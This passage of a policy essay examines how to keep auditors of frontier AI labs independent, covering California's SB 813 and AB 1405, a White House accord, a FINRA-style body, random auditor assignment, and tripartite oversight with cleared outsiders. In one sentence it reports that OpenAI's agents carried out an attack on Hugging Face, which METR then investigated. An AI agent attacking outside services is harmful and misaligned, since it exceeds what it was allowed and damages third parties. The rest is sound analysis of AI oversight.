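SB 813 derives partly from Ball's proposal. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An earlier version might have protected certified developers in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but under the final version an audit is only evidence that a court may consider. That change makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also gives labs less reason to volunteer for an audit.

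Approved organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each lab. They may remove material to protect trade secrets or national security, but must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years. This is better than unexplained deletion, but the law assigns nobody to check whether a removal was justified.

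The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from selling the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and auditors may not punish their own whistleblowers. The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Carpenter and Moss look for this kind of policy shift, but the summaries don't show who asked for it.

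California's laws may matter most as preparation for mandatory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that they are a first step towards audit requirements, and that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper describes a draft bill under which the federal government would license the auditors that labs hire. This would leave the labs' influence over auditors in place and give federal officials a way to drop an auditor whose findings they disliked.

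The White House accord requires the least. It lets each company use either an outside auditor or an outside "evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. It also has no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report.

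Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, called this a giant loophole and asked who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from stricter requirements, but Duflo and colleagues answered the same question with re-checks.

Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-led body would probably improve on the accord. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so firms can't choose another regulator, although the members still fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

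FINRA's record is mixed. Its own 2009 review found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before the government stopped him. The review blamed poor procedures more than favouritism, and the SEC also missed the fraud for years. A similar body for AI with five main members would lose a fifth of its income if one lab left, so membership would have to be compulsory. CAISI could hardly supervise such a body on its present budget.

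### A version of Gujarat for AI

A better scheme could keep private auditors but stop labs from choosing them or paying them directly. A law could charge each large lab a fixed annual fee, pay the auditors from that fund, and assign each lab an auditor at random from an approved list. A public tester would repeat part of every audit. If five labs paid $5 million each, the fund would hold $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISSI's allocation.

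The fund would have to cover computing power, which labs now often donate. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It did the work with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. METR still published an unflattering account, but another evaluator might be more careful about criticizing a donor. The Gujarat example also suggests that an audit costing less than the tests it claims to include is a warning sign, and one that is easy to check.

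Whoever keeps the list of approved auditors could capture the scheme. A security agency that controlled it could remove auditors who objected to its projects. The list would be safer with a state such as California, or with a board that draws members from several governments and publishes its reasons for every removal. Auditors should also disclose their government income, because some of the large consultancies that might audit labs sell a great deal to the Pentagon, and rules about ties to the lab don't cover that.

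### Giving an outside group the regulator's powers

In 1991 the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which keeps the regulator and adds a public-interest group as a check. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue the company for breaking the law.

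A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate. The company complies without being forced, and the regulator forgives honest mistakes, which is cheaper for both than constant litigation. But long acquaintance and discretion also make capture easy. Rotating inspectors or removing their discretion reduces capture but also destroys the cooperation. A third party who can see each deal and challenge a corrupt one lets the regulator and the company keep cooperating.

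A company could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that a rival organisation can expose and replace a group that has grown too friendly with the company. They also recognised that a zealous group might sue over everything and wreck useful compromises.

American environmental law has part of this arrangement. Under the Clean Water Act, factories must publicly report what they discharge into rivers. People harmed by the pollution may sue after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. When federal enforcement fell in the early 1980s, environmental groups brought many such suits, often using the companies' own reports as evidence. The right to sue was most useful when the government was enforcing the law less, and a similar right would be most needed when an overseer has been captured.

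The state AI laws do not let private parties sue to enforce them. Wilson Sonsini reports that New York's law expressly bars private suits, as Illinois's does. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. If an elected attorney general lost interest, or took donations from a lab's backers, no one else could enforce the law in their place.

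A right to sue would also be hard to use in federal court, where plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury. Someone who fishes in a polluted river can show this, but a safety group would struggle to show that a lab's skipped test had injured any of its members. State courts often apply looser rules, so state law is a more promising place to try tripartism.

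Choosing the group is also harder for AI than it was for rivers. Several prominent safety organisations have received money from investors in Anthropic, and groups that oppose regulation also have industry backers. A law could appoint two groups with different funders, require both to publish their donors, and let others apply for the positions every few years. Having two groups would also make it harder for a lab to use a friendly one against a competitor.

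### Secrecy and cleared outsiders

Tripartism assumes that the regulator can share what it knows. Commercial confidentiality is the barrier to sharing most of a lab's safety records, and a contract with penalties for leaks could address it. The full reports that Illinois labs must keep would be natural to share.

A contract cannot open classified material such as the NSA's threshold for frontier models. Private auditing can also make information harder for the public to get, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies' records but not a private auditor's files.

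Secrecy can also defeat a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people there. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because the challengers couldn't prove that this had happened or was about to. The evidence they needed was secret. A group that suspected an agency of steering a lab would probably face the same problem.

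An American example suggests that outside experts with security clearances would help. Since 2015, the court that approves intelligence surveillance in secret has kept a list of such experts, whom it can ask to argue for privacy. Without them, the judges would usually hear only from the government. But the judges decide when to call them and which documents are relevant.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has more independence. Most of its five members work part-time, and they can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 the board published a report on the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The report is strong evidence that outsiders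 with clearances can contradict an agency, although the board examined the programme only after Edward Snowden's leak made it public. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to take formal decisions.

If a public-interest group's representatives held clearances, they couldn't tell the group's members what they had seen. They might come to share the agency's view, or fall silent. The agency would also have power over them, because American courts have largely declined to review clearance decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

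Cleared representatives would therefore need protection. A department other than the one under review could decide on their clearances, and they could serve fixed terms. They should be free to say publicly that they object to a decision, even if they can't say why, and to explain their reasons to the congressional intelligence committees. They could also attend the talks in which officials ask a lab to delay or change a model, so that somebody outside both organisations would know what each side had asked for.
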